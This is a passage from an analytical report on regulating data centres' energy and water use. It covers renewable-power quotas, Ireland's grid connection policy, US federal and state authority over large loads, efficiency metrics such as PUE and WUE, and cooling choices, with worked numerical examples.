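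China set a higher share earlier, but only for its national computing hubs. Its planners have designated eight regions as hubs, several in the windy and sunny north and west, to draw data centres away from the crowded coast. Government plans from 2023 and 2024 called for new data centres in the hubs to get more than 80% of their electricity from green sources by the end of 2025. In 2025 the planning and energy authorities added that share to their yearly renewable-power quotas. They measure compliance mainly through green certificates, and said they would monitor data centres that year without penalising those that fell short.

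The hub policy could do more for the climate than the quota. A data centre in Inner Mongolia can connect to new wind farms nearby, while one in Shanghai may have to buy certificates from wind farms in Inner Mongolia without using their power. However, the planners put some hubs near the big coastal cities because users there want quick responses.

### European Union plans

The European Union has no binding renewable target for data centres, which Ebert and Herbrich consider a major limitation. Operators of sites with at least 500 kW of computing equipment must report how much renewable energy they use. The Commission calculates a "renewable energy factor", the share of a data centre's energy that comes from renewable sources, but publishes it only in aggregate.

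The Commission plans to label data centres from A to G, starting in August 2027, according to *EU-Rechenzentren* (2026), an overview on a German investment site dated 24 November. The rating would depend on how efficiently a site uses electricity and water. The label would show the energy source only as additional information, so an efficient data centre that ran entirely on gas could in principle earn an A. The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed in June 2026, is still under negotiation in the Parliament and the Council.

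One proposal in the German debate would make certificates much harder to use as paperwork. Sebastian Belz, writing for the business newspaper Handelsblatt's events arm, suggested that a guarantee of origin should count only in these circumstances:

- The plant generated the power in the same 15 minutes in which the data centre used it.
- Both are in the same bidding zone, an area with a single wholesale electricity price.
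- The plant is no more than ten years old.

The zone condition would exclude Norwegian hydropower for a German site. The age condition is a rough proxy for additionality, because it would exclude most old dams anywhere but admit a wind farm built in 2018 with no data centre in mind. The 15-minute condition would be the most expensive. Smart meters already record consumption at that interval, so the main task would be to timestamp each certificate. The Commission has not adopted any of these conditions.

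### Ireland's connection policy

National regulators can also set conditions when a data centre asks to join the grid. Le Goff (2025), in *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI*, notes that connection procedures in the EU differ from country to country and can include requirements on energy sourcing. This gives regulators strong leverage, because a data centre without a connection has to generate all its own power to operate.

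Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015, according to the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), the country's energy regulator. On 12 December 2025 the CRU published new conditions for connecting to the grid, as DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) reports. The policy applies only to data centres, despite its title, and covers all new applications, according to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025).

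A new data centre must do two things about its power supply:

- Provide generation or storage, on the site or nearby, that matches the maximum demand it has requested. This plant must also sell into the wholesale market, so that it supports the whole system. The duty applies from 10 megavolt-amperes, roughly 10 MW, according to Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026).
- Cover at least 80% of its annual demand with additional renewable projects in the Republic of Ireland. It has six years from the day it is first connected to live power to reach that share.

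The CRU has tried to define "additional" in a way that officials can check. A renewable project does not count if it has, or ever had, a contract under one of the state's support schemes. This test can accept projects that are not additional and reject ones that are. An unsubsidised wind farm that a developer had already planned for other customers would count. A wind farm whose subsidy has ended would not count, even if its owner would close it without a new buyer, although keeping it open would add as much clean power as building another like it.

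For a data centre that draws a constant 100 MW, 80% of its annual demand is about 700,000 MWh. A wind farm that produces 30% of its capacity on average would need a capacity of about 270 MW to supply that. The developer would also need another 100 MW of plant or storage to match the data centre's demand on the grid. The wind farm's output would match the 80% only over the year as a whole, so a surplus from a stormy January could offset a shortfall in a calm week in July. During that week, the 100 MW plant or the rest of the grid would have to fill the gap.

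The law firm Matheson, which advises buyers of renewable power, called the return of the renewable duty "somewhat unexpected" because the CRU had left it out of the draft it published in February 2025. Wind Energy Ireland welcomed the duty in *New CRU policy for large energy users*, and the trade group's chief executive, Noel Cunniffe, predicted that it would support new wind farms. The wind industry would benefit from the rule, but its reasoning is sound, because a developer who can show a bank a long contract with a data centre finds it easier to borrow.

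The developers have six years because wind farms take a long time to plan and build. In the meantime a data centre can run on whatever the grid supplies, as long as it shows the grid operators a credible plan before it connects. If it connects in 2029 and its wind farm is still not built by 2035, disconnecting it would harm its customers as well as its owner. A fine would be easier to impose, but some owners might prefer to pay it rather than comply.

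The policy will also have a limited effect on the growth that worried the CRU. EirGrid, which runs the Irish transmission grid, expects data-centre demand to rise from 9.4 TWh in 2025 to 14.6 TWh in 2034, or 31% of the country's electricity. That forecast is based on demand that data centres have already contracted for, and the new rules cover only new applications, so most of the increase will probably come without any duty to add renewable supply.

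Developers may nevertheless prefer the new conditions to the old ones, because a rule that requires a wind farm and a power plant is expensive but possible to plan for. In 2021 the CRU told grid operators to offer a connection only where this fitted the needs of the system. The CRU had said that it did not consider a moratorium appropriate, but the law firm William Fry, in *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, judges that the result was a de facto moratorium.

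### The Clean Cloud Act

Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and John Fetterman introduced the Clean Cloud Act in April 2025, and Congress has not passed it. It would cover data centres and cryptocurrency mines with more than 100 kW of computing equipment, about the power draw of a single dense rack. The Environmental Protection Agency would set a limit on emissions per unit of electricity, starting at the regional grid average and falling by 11% a year. Operators would at first pay $20 for each tonne above the limit, and the fee would rise every year by $10 plus inflation.

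In a region where the grid emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, a 100 MW data centre that uses only grid power causes about 350,000 tonnes of emissions a year. After the first 11% cut, it would be about 38,500 tonnes over the limit and owe roughly $770,000. That is less than a dollar per MWh, which a company that pays perhaps $50 or more per MWh for electricity would hardly notice. The company would feel pressure later, as the limit fell and the fee rose.

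A fee lets the operator choose between buying clean power, moving to a cleaner region and paying. It is also the only one of the four designs that puts a direct price on gas. But its effect depends heavily on how the agency would treat a contract with a distant wind farm. If certificates could lower a data centre's emissions on paper regardless of where or when the power was generated, the standard would have the same weakness as Germany's renewable share.

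### Gas turbines on the site

Where the grid cannot connect a large data centre for years, its owner may build a gas plant beside it. Ralph Hintemann of the Borderstep Institute, a German research body, told the local news site osna.fm that "the grid does not provide enough connection capacity" at the planned sites. EdgeConneX, a data-centre company, plans a 170 MW site in Maintal, near Frankfurt, that will run on a gas turbine until its grid connection arrives in 2037. Osna.fm lists similar projects, including a 61 MW gas plant that the utility E.ON and the data-centre company CyrusOne are building.

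Germany's renewable duty would not stop the Maintal turbine. The law applies to a data centre's consumption on an accounting basis, and its wording does not exclude power that the operator generates itself. The owner could therefore burn gas on the site and buy renewable certificates for every megawatt-hour. At full load all year, a 170 MW turbine would generate about 1.5 TWh and, at roughly half a tonne per MWh, emit about 750,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A large modern gas plant on the grid emits about a quarter less for the same electricity, because it also generates power from its exhaust heat.

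Elon Musk's company xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers to power its supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee, because it wanted the machine running within months, sooner than the local utility could supply enough power. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits there, treated the turbines as temporary equipment that needed no permit in the first year. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project on behalf of local residents, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs in spring 2025. The city's mayor said that only 15 were running, but a thermal camera on a later flight detected heat from 33.

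In July 2025 the department granted a permit, valid until January 2027, for 15 turbines totalling 247 MW. When it did, the turbines had already been emitting nitrogen oxides and formaldehyde for about a year beside neighbourhoods with poor air quality. Officials could have applied an ordinary pollution rule from the start without knowing anything about xAI's computing, but nobody had decided whether turbines on trailers counted as a power plant. Opponents had to count the turbines from an aircraft.

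Supporters of on-site gas are partly right that it spares other customers the cost of new lines and leaves more power on the grid for them. But a site that must be reliable without the grid needs spare turbines, and the IEA estimates that 170 MW of demand would require 220 to 290 MW of turbine capacity. Data centres that buy these turbines compete with utilities for the same equipment and gas. The turbines also pollute the air of people who live nearby, which certificates from a wind farm elsewhere cannot offset.

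Ireland's policy faces the same problem, but it starts from reliability. The CRU wants plant or storage that operators can switch on when the grid is short of power, to prevent blackouts on calm evenings. A battery would meet the wording, but one that runs for four hours does not help much in a windless week, so many developers will probably choose gas. A&L Goodbody's *Ireland's new Large Energy Users (LEUs) connection policy* (2026) describes an incentive to invest in renewable gas, which is made from farm and food waste, alongside wind farms and storage. Ireland produces little renewable gas today, so for some years the turbines would mostly burn fossil gas. Because the plant must sell into the wholesale market, its emissions will depend on how often the grid needs it, which could be rarely in a wet and windy year.

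## Rules on size, efficiency and grid connection

Most data centre owners want a grid connection, although a gas plant on site can spare them the wait for one. They ask the utility for a number of megawatts, and the utility sizes its lines and transformers to match. Once the site opens, a meter records its demand, usually every 15 minutes or every hour, because large customers pay for their highest demand as well as their total consumption. Lawmakers choose a megawatt threshold more often than any other trigger, mainly because they can take a site's figure from a contract or a bill.

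### Thresholds from 20 to 100 MW

The numbers that governments use or propose differ by a factor of five, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| Threshold | Rule | What counts | When officials know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | Sanders's moratorium bill (with dense racks or liquid cooling) | Rated capacity or peak load | Capacity from the drawings, peak load after opening |
| 20 MW | US Energy Department proposal, October 2025 | Demand of a customer that connects to the transmission grid | At the application |
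| 50 MW | Federal orders to grid operators, June 2026 | Peak load of one site that connects above 69 kilovolts | As a forecast at the application, as a measurement later |
| 75 MW | Texas large-load law, 2025 | Total load that a customer requests at one site | At the application |
| 100 MW | RECLAIM Act, a bill in Congress | Contracted peak demand | When the customer signs |
| 100 MW | Trump's order on faster permits | New load dedicated to AI | Only as the owner's plan |

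The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity transmission, chose a threshold of 50 MW although the Energy Department had proposed 20 MW, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*. The average US data centre in 2025, at 40 MW, would exceed the department's threshold but not FERC's. New York also chose a 50 MW threshold for its pause on permits.

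A campus's measured size can depend on whether its on-site generation is subtracted. A campus that uses 200 MW and generates 170 MW behind its own meter normally draws only 30 MW from the grid, so an official who measured at the connection would put it below 50 MW. If the generators fail, the campus may need all 200 MW from the grid at once. FERC has preliminarily found it unjust to let large customers subtract their own generation to lower their transmission charges. It told grid operators to limit the practice by setting a size threshold in megawatts, and to charge for some services on a campus's full demand even if the campus is drawing nothing from the grid.

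Rules on size also need a common-ownership clause like the one in Sanders's bill, or an owner could split a 180 MW campus among four subsidiaries with 45 MW each. FERC's definition refers to a "single-site" customer, which leaves unclear whether two plots separated by a road count as one site. Even a clear ownership clause would miss two independent landlords who lease neighbouring halls on the same substation to the same AI company.

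Requests can also overstate demand, because developers often submit the same project to several utilities and build it only once. Late in 2025 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had more than 200 GW of large-load requests, well over twice the state's peak demand of about 85 GW in August 2023. Texas now requires applicants to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, and FERC wants grid operators to do the same. A threshold based on requested load is easy to apply early, but the regulator will spend some of its effort on projects that are never built.

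### Power usage effectiveness and the rebound

A rule on size limits how much electricity a site can take. A rule on efficiency limits how much of it the site can spend on anything other than computing, and nearly all such rules use power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = total electricity the data centre uses in a year ÷ electricity its computing equipment uses in that year

At a PUE of 1.5, a site uses half a unit of electricity on cooling, power conversion and lighting for every unit that its servers, storage and network use. A PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. The calculation covers a full year because cooling takes more power in summer.

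A data centre with a 150 MW grid connection and a PUE of 1.5 can run 100 MW of computing, with the other 50 MW going to overhead. If the owner installs better cooling and the PUE falls to 1.2, the same connection can support 125 MW of computing (150 ÷ 1.2). The site then does a quarter more computing and still uses 150 MW. If the owner instead keeps computing at 100 MW, total use falls to 120 MW, leaving 30 MW for other customers.

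Economists call this a rebound, where people respond to an efficiency gain by using more, which cancels some or all of the saving. Here it cancels the whole saving because the grid connection limited how much computing the owner could run. A bank that needs only 100 MW of computing would keep the saving, but AI developers who wait years for power are more likely to use the connection's full capacity.

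PUE can get worse even when a site uses less electricity. If the computing equipment uses 100 MW and the overhead is 20 MW, the PUE is 1.2. If the operator then fits the same work onto fewer servers, the equipment might need only 80 MW. Overhead might fall only to 18 MW, because some of it doesn't shrink with the servers. Total use would drop from 120 to 98 MW, but the PUE would rise to 1.225. The ratio also counts all electricity that enters a rack as computing. Based on Mughees and colleagues' figures for power supplies and voltage regulators, about 12–17% of that electricity never reaches the chips.

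*Plateau That Never Comes* (Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) examines the sustainability reports of Google, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Meta and Equinix. All five reported gains in efficiency or cleaner power while continuing to expand, and none claimed that its total use would level off. Large data centres already run at a PUE of about 1.1–1.2, so they have little overhead left to cut. The reports don't show that better efficiency caused the growth, since AI demand would probably have driven most of it anyway, but they are good evidence that consumption can easily rise even when PUE is low.

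### Efficiency limits in Germany and China

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act limits PUE for data centres of 300 kW or more. Sites that opened before July 2026 must reach 1.5 from July 2027 and 1.3 from July 2030. Newer sites must reach 1.2 within two years of opening. In 2024 China's planners called for a national average PUE below 1.5 by the end of 2025, with at most 1.25 at new large sites and 1.2 in the national computing hubs. China also sets different targets for warmer and cooler regions, according to *The Fallacy of Sustainable Generative AI* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2026).

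PUE limits are fairly easy to enforce, because an inspector needs only two meters, one at the grid connection and one at the supply to the racks. They are also a small burden for the largest builders. In the first EU-wide data, the average PUE was 1.36 overall and about 1.21 for sites above 10 MW. A new AI campus with liquid cooling can meet a limit of 1.2 without much trouble, whereas a company with an old server room may have to rebuild its cooling or move its machines to another company's data centre. The cost therefore probably falls mostly on sites that do little AI.

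An efficiency limit can save no more than the electricity a site uses for overhead, which is about 26% of its total at a PUE of 1.36. The IEA expects EU data centres to use 114 TWh in 2030, up from 68 TWh in 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges*. If that forecast assumes today's average PUE, removing all the overhead would save about 30 TWh and leave about 84 TWh. The forecast probably assumes some improvement already, which would make the possible saving smaller.

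### European reporting and the A-to-G label

The EU has so far required data centres to disclose their resource use rather than limit it. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive, operators of data centres with more than 500 kW of computing equipment must report their installed power, energy and water use, data traffic and other figures by 15 May each year, according to Travers Smith's *Too Big to Ignore*, though the public sees only aggregate figures. Data centres above 1 MW must also reuse their waste heat unless they can show that this is technically or economically unfeasible. Any company that uses more than 85 terajoules a year, an average of 2.7 MW, needs a certified energy management system by October 2027. Most member states missed the October 2025 deadline for writing the directive's changes into national law, so some of these dates may slip.

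The Oxford researchers Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue in *The efficiency paradox in EU data centre policy*, a May 2026 summary of their criticism, that operators can expand without limit while keeping or even improving their average scores. An owner who built a second 150 MW site beside the first, with the same PUE, would indeed report the same score while using twice the electricity.

They want operators to explain how much extra water or energy each improvement used and to measure it against a common baseline that accounts for local water shortages. The Commission would then track when the gains level off. Their claim that operators have to build larger facilities to keep their scores low is weaker, since they concede that no open data show what happens to operators who stop investing. Large sites do have lower PUEs on average, but one would also expect this if larger sites were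 simply more efficient to cool.

The Commission adopted the planned A-to-G label on 21 September 2026, after the Oxford summary appeared. A database will generate a new label for each site every year. The March draft, set out in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), required a PUE of at most 1.15 for class A, 1.25 for class B and 1.35 for class C. Under those limits, the average EU site would get a D and the average site above 10 MW would get a B.

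The label doesn't close the gap that the Oxford researchers described. It won't show a site's total electricity use, it sets no limit on energy or water, and the other data on each site stay confidential, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026). The Guardian reported in April that US technology companies had lobbied the EU to keep data-centre emissions secret. Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticised the draft for leaving out the efficiency of the computing equipment. That is a large omission, because a data centre can have an excellent PUE even when its servers are idle.

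In *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*, Peters (2026) presented different objections on behalf of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. The complaint about geography has some merit. An operator in Finland can cool with outside air for most of the year, while one in southern Spain needs chillers or evaporative cooling, and a single scale would grade them as if they had the same choices. China's regional targets avoid this problem, though they also make allowances for owners who build in hot places.

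The Commission may set binding limits next. It is consulting until 14 December 2026 on minimum standards for new and retrofitted data centres, and expects to adopt them in the second quarter of 2027, according to Mondaq's *Data Centres*. The standards would cover energy efficiency, water, waste heat and services to the grid. If the Commission again measures efficiency by PUE alone, an operator could meet the standard and still grow as fast as its grid connection allowed.

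### Who pays for the connection

Connection terms address a data centre's total load, which efficiency rules do not. New demand can raise or lower other customers' bills. For example, a utility that has to recover $1 billion of fixed costs a year from sales of 10 TWh would charge $100 per MWh to cover them. If a data centre buys another 2 TWh a year and needs no new equipment, the charge falls to about $83. If the utility has to spend an extra $300 million a year on lines and power plants to serve the data centre, and spreads that across all customers, the charge rises to about $108. It would stay at $100 if the extra spending were $200 million a year.

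Data-centre demand has been linked to both falling and rising electricity rates. Latham & Watkins' *The Rise in Data Centers and Energy Bills* (2026) reports that rates in North Dakota fell by nearly one cent per kilowatt-hour between 2019 and 2024, partly because of data-centre demand. In the summer of 2025, rates rose by up to 20% in the region of PJM, the grid operator for 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois and for Washington, DC, partly because of expected data-centre demand. Ageing lines and storm repairs also push up bills, so rate changes alone do not measure the effect of data centres.

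The larger risk for households is that a data centre is never built, or is built at half its planned size, after the utility has added capacity for the full project. States have responded with longer contracts, separate rate classes, charges for grid upgrades and minimum bills, often based on about 80% of the contracted demand.

AEP Ohio, a utility that serves Columbus and much of central Ohio, stopped signing new data-centre connections there in March 2023 because customers had requested more power than its lines could carry. In July 2025 the state regulator approved a special tariff for new data centres above 25 MW. For up to 12 years, including a four-year build-up, they must pay for at least 85% of the power they requested, so a customer that requested 100 MW and uses 40 MW pays for 85 MW. They must also prove that they can afford this, and must pay an exit fee if they cancel.

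After the tariff took effect, data-centre requests to AEP Ohio fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Some of the lost 17 GW was probably speculative, and some may have belonged to real projects that went to another state. The utility's total doesn't show how much of the drop came from each, but its planners now have a more credible number to build for. The tariff applies only to data centres, so a steelworks of the same size avoids it. Data-centre companies thought this unfair, and they have a point, at least about who pays for a substation, because a steelworks can also cancel its plans.

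FERC wants a similar protection for the transmission grid. Its June 2026 orders to the six regional grid operators under its authority called for agreements in which large customers commit to a minimum contribution, backed by credit, before the grid owner builds for them. The money would cover the risk that a project fails and keep upgrade costs off other customers' bills until the site is running.

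The same question of who pays arises on a larger scale with power plants. PJM's July 2026 auction, in which it buys generating capacity years ahead, fell 6,831 MW short of what it needed. PJM proposed a one-time purchase of up to that amount, with commitments of up to 15 years. In September FERC approved the price cap but suspended the purchase until 28 February 2027, mainly over who should pay, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*. PJM wanted to charge each local area according to its expected growth in demand. FERC was concerned that this could miss large loads already in PJM's baseline forecast, leaving other areas to pay for plants those loads had made necessary.

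### Cutting off large customers when power is short

Curtailment means reducing a customer's supply when the grid is short of power. Utilities build enough capacity to meet demand in a few peak hours a year and have spare capacity in most other hours, so a data centre that accepts curtailment at the peak needs far less new capacity than one that doesn't.

*Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, estimates how much constant new load the 22 largest US grid areas could take if its owners cut back whenever total demand would otherwise exceed the peaks that each area already plans for. It does this by adding the new load to hourly demand in those areas, which cover about 95% of the country's peak demand.

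| Share of the new load's yearly consumption that owners give up | New load the grids could serve |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 98 GW |
| 1% | 126 GW |

An owner who gives up 0.25% of a site's maximum annual electricity use loses the equivalent of about 22 hours a year at full power. Interruptions would last 1.7 hours on average, and the site could keep running at reduced power during most of them. The smallest of the three estimates is more than the 50 GW the IEA expects from all the AI sites it tracks worldwide once they are complete.

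These are upper estimates for any particular place. The Duke study compared demand with total supply and did not model whether local lines could carry the power. A substation at capacity cannot serve more demand, even if the region has spare generation. The study also used past demand, so the spare capacity shrinks as new customers connect. It did not test whether data centres would cut back, which would be easy for batch jobs, costly for some training and hardest for inference. Many operators would instead run diesel generators, which would keep the computers running but pollute the air nearby.

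Some customers already accept limits in return for a faster connection. Perkins Coie's *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (2026) gives FERC's example of a 1,000 MW site with 900 MW of its own generation, which could buy 100 MW of guaranteed grid service. PJM would plan for only 100 MW, and protective equipment would stop the site from drawing more if its generators failed. FERC has asked the other five operators for similar services, and for temporary service that customers can use while the grid owner builds the upgrades.

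Texas made curtailment a legal duty through Senate Bill 6, which its legislature passed in June 2025. The law applies to sites of 75 MW or more unless the state's utility commission sets a lower threshold. Applicants must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and show that they control the land. Sites that connect after 31 December 2025 must install equipment that lets the utility cut their supply when the grid operator orders blackouts. In an emergency, the operator can also tell sites with enough backup generation to switch to it. The duty applies equally to bitcoin mines and AI campuses, but it will disrupt the mines less because they can stop and restart their machines without losing anyone's work.

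### Federal and state authority

PJM planned a region-wide rule under which new large customers that had not arranged matching new generation would lose power before others in a shortage. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October 2026 because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM kept only a registry to which utilities report their largest customers.

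The division of authority over electricity between federal and state regulators dates from the Federal Power Act of 1935. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, while the states regulate retail sales, local distribution and the choice of power plants. A large data centre falls under both because it usually buys power at retail but connects directly to the interstate grid.

In October 2025 the Energy Department argued that grid connections for large loads fall under FERC. State regulators opposed the idea. The following June, FERC asserted exclusive authority only over how grid operators study and provide transmission service for large loads, and declined to settle the rest "at this time", according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection To Revise Tariff To Expedite Data Center Development*. Commissioner Lindsay See said that FERC should complement the work of states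 and utilities, not displace it, as Holland & Knight (2026) reported. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would use the full extent of its authority "if our hand is forced".

The October decision leaves the order of disconnection to the states. Commissioner David Rosner said that data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but that state regulators must write the rule, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. This makes legal sense, but a shortage in PJM affects all its states at once, so a state that protected its data centres would pass part of the shortage to its neighbours. It might also attract developers from those states. Neither FERC nor a single state can easily prevent this.

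Authority over the grid is less divided in Texas because the state's main grid lies within its borders and is largely outside the control of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The state legislature could therefore set the size threshold, the payments and the order of disconnection.

Grid operators filed their answers to the June orders in November. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reports that PJM proposed to study large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review, while others focused on flexible demand, bring-your-own-capacity rules and clearer costs. FERC had said in June that studying a large load should take no more than 60 to 90 days. PJM's review would cover more than that, but developers in a hurry will still compare its length with the few months it might take to bring in trailer-mounted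 gas turbines.

Several bills pending in Congress would shift some power over rates from the states to the federal government. Courts have not yet tested how far federal authority over data centres extends. *Some lawmakers want to rein in data centers. It's not that simple* (Davidson, 2026) reports that Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard Law School, expects FERC and the states to eventually claim authority over the same case, leaving judges to decide. Until then, an operator in most of the country has to satisfy FERC's rules on transmission lines and the state's rules on electricity bills.

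## Rules on cooling water

A data centre's owner can reduce the electricity used for cooling by evaporating water, or save water by using more electricity, so a rule on one resource usually affects use of the other. Lawmakers writing water rules can mostly ignore what the computers do, because servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat whether they are training a model or processing payroll.

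### How heat leaves the building

Cooling has two stages. Air or liquid first carries heat away from the servers, and the building then releases that heat outdoors. As Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, explain, the first stage consumes no water directly. Even when liquid runs through the racks, it circulates in a sealed loop. Nearly all the water use comes from the second stage, for which owners have three main options:

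- Evaporative cooling: water evaporates, usually in a cooling tower, and carries the heat away.
- Dry cooling: fans blow outdoor air over coils, and electric chillers help when the air is too hot.
- Hybrid cooling: a dry system runs for most of the year, and the operator evaporates water only on hot days.

"Closed-loop liquid cooling" describes only the first stage of cooling, so the term doesn't show how much water a site uses. The AI Now Institute's *Specify Requirements Around Liquid Cooling Versus Evaporative Air Cooling* sensibly advises cities to write the cooling type into local rules, but it also says that liquid cooling uses little or no water. Meta's campus in Lebanon, Indiana, has a sealed liquid loop but has still secured up to 30 million litres of water a day, mainly for the hottest days. Cities would do better to ask how a building releases its heat.

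News From The States reported an industry claim from Nevada. Bob Sweetin, an energy lawyer, told lawmakers that a medium-sized data centre once used 300 million gallons (1.1 billion litres) a year for cooling and can now use 1 to 3 million gallons with a closed loop. That saving is possible only if the second stage of cooling is almost entirely dry.

Evaporative cooling can bring a cooling loop below the temperature of the outdoor air, which a dry cooler cannot do. Evaporation works best in dry air, so it saves the most electricity in deserts, where water is scarcest. Liquid-cooled AI servers can run on a loop at around 40°C, compared with about 29°C for air-cooled servers, so dry cooling is enough for more of the year. But air still removes about a fifth or more of the heat from a liquid-cooled rack.

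A limit on evaporation may burden an older data hall of ordinary servers more than a new AI campus. Microsoft has requested water for a large AI site in Wisconsin, but only to cool the servers that do not run AI.

### Which water a rule counts

Withdrawal is the water a site takes, and consumption is the part it doesn't return, mostly because it evaporates. Data centres consume about 75% of what they withdraw, compared with about 12% for public water supplies as a whole. Some sites consume a much smaller share. Google's air-cooled data centre in Storey County, Nevada, consumed about 200,000 of the 1.9 million gallons it withdrew in 2023, according to Nevada Policy's *Are Data Centers Too Thirsty for the Desert?*, a think-tank article. Regulators can limit consumption to protect a river or an aquifer, or limit withdrawal to protect pipes and treatment plants.

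Most US data centres use drinking water from a public utility. Some use reclaimed water, which is treated wastewater. Amazon's *How AWS uses recycled water in data centers* presents this as a way to preserve drinking water. Using reclaimed water saves treatment capacity, but a cooling tower evaporates just as much reclaimed water as drinking water. If a city would otherwise return its treated wastewater to the river, people downstream lose the same amount either way.

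The difference between annual and peak-day use matters most to a water utility, which has to size its equipment for the hottest days. The peaking factor is the highest daily use divided by the average daily use. Han and colleagues put it at 1.5 to 2.5 for other customers taken together and at 3 to 10 for data centres, with higher values in cool climates. The request for the Wisconsin site was 700,000 gallons (2.6 million litres) on its peak day, against an expected average of 23,000 gallons a day, a factor of about 30.

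By one estimate, 100 MW of computing with some form of evaporative cooling needs a water supply of about 2 to 9.5 million litres a day, and more in hot climates. US data centres would account for only 0.6–1.1% of public water withdrawals in 2030 if they kept using water at the 2024 rate. By then they could also need new water supply capacity of 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day, a range that includes New York City's average supply of about 1,000 million. The capacity estimate assumes a peaking factor of 4.5 everywhere, and the peaks would not all fall on the same day. It is more useful for judging the scale of the problem than for working out what any one town must build.

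### Water usage effectiveness

Most reporting rules use water usage effectiveness (WUE):

WUE = litres of water consumed on site in a year ÷ kilowatt-hours used by the computing equipment

Han and colleagues collected figures, some of them estimates, for 12 large operators in 2024. Company averages ranged from 0.06 to 1.36 litres of water per kWh, with weighted averages of 0.55 for the largest technology companies and 0.65 for colocation firms.

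Comparisons with an industry average need some care because the average can change. Amazon's *Just back from WEFTEC*, an October 2025 article, compared the company's 0.15 litres with an industry average of 0.36. For the following year, Amazon reported 0.12 litres against an average of 0.84, according to WaterTechOnline's *Amazon reports industry-leading data center water efficiency*. Amazon's own figure fell by a fifth, but its claimed lead grew from about 2.4 times to seven times mainly because the benchmark more than doubled.

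WUE also leaves out several things that matter to a community:

- Growth: a site that doubles its computing at the same WUE uses twice the water.
- Peak days: an annual average hides the days on which a utility might run short.
- Source: a litre of drinking water counts the same as a litre of reclaimed water.
- Local scarcity: a litre in a desert counts the same as a litre beside a great river.
- Power plants: water used to generate the site's electricity doesn't count.

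Local scarcity can matter far more than efficiency. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a withdrawal of 14 million litres a day would take 0.05% of the water available during a drought on the Missouri River and 104% on Arizona's Salt River. A site would have the same WUE on either river.

Han and colleagues propose a peak WUE, measured on the day when water use per kilowatt-hour is highest. If the computing load is steady, this equals the annual WUE times the peaking factor. A site with an annual WUE of 0.15 and a factor of 6.5 would have a peak WUE of about 1.0, so it would need a large supply pipe despite its low annual figure.

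### Adding the power plant's water

Thermal power plants also evaporate water for cooling, so a site that saves water by using more electricity causes some extra consumption elsewhere. The total is:

Total water = E × WUE + E × PUE × G

E is the electricity used by the computing equipment, PUE is the site's total electricity use divided by E, and G is the water that power plants consume per kilowatt-hour. Suppose 100 MW of computing runs all year, so E is 876 GWh, on a grid where G is 2 litres per kWh.

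| Illustrative site | Evaporative cooling | Dry cooling |
|---|---|---|
| WUE (litres per kWh) | 1.8 | 0 |
| PUE | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Water on site (billion litres a year) | 1.58 | 0 |
| Water at power plants (billion litres a year) | 2.10 | 2.45 |
| Total (billion litres a year) | 3.68 | 2.45 |

Dry cooling needs an extra 175 GWh, which uses about 0.35 billion litres of water at power plants but saves 1.58 billion on site. Dry cooling uses more water in total only if the grid uses more than 9 litres per kWh (1.8 ÷ 0.2).

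Researchers cited by the University of Colorado estimate that generating electricity for US data centres consumed about 211 billion gallons of water in 2023, over twelve times what the sites consumed directly. Data centres used roughly 176 TWh that year, so the average was about 4.5 litres per kWh, well below 9. At that average, the dry site in the example still uses less water, 5.5 billion litres against 6.3 billion.

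Whether dry cooling saves water overall depends heavily on how much extra electricity it needs. The example assumes 17% more than a cooling tower, whereas Akinade and colleagues give 25–40% more, measured by PUE. At 40%, the break-even point falls to 3.75 litres per kWh, and the dry site would use slightly more water than the evaporative one on an average US grid. At 8%, it rises to about 19 litres per kWh, and dry cooling would save water almost anywhere.

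Grid averages can also mislead. Much of the water that researchers attribute to electricity evaporates from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams, and it would evaporate whether or not another data centre opened. The water consumption a new site adds depends on which plants produce its extra power. Gas plants use some water, and wind and solar farms use very little.

A single total also combines water from different places. According to Han and colleagues, power plants mostly use water that is not fit to drink. A town with a small treatment plant might reasonably prefer the use of a billion litres of river water at a distant power station to the use of half a billion litres from the town's own supply.

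### Southern Nevada's ban on evaporative cooling

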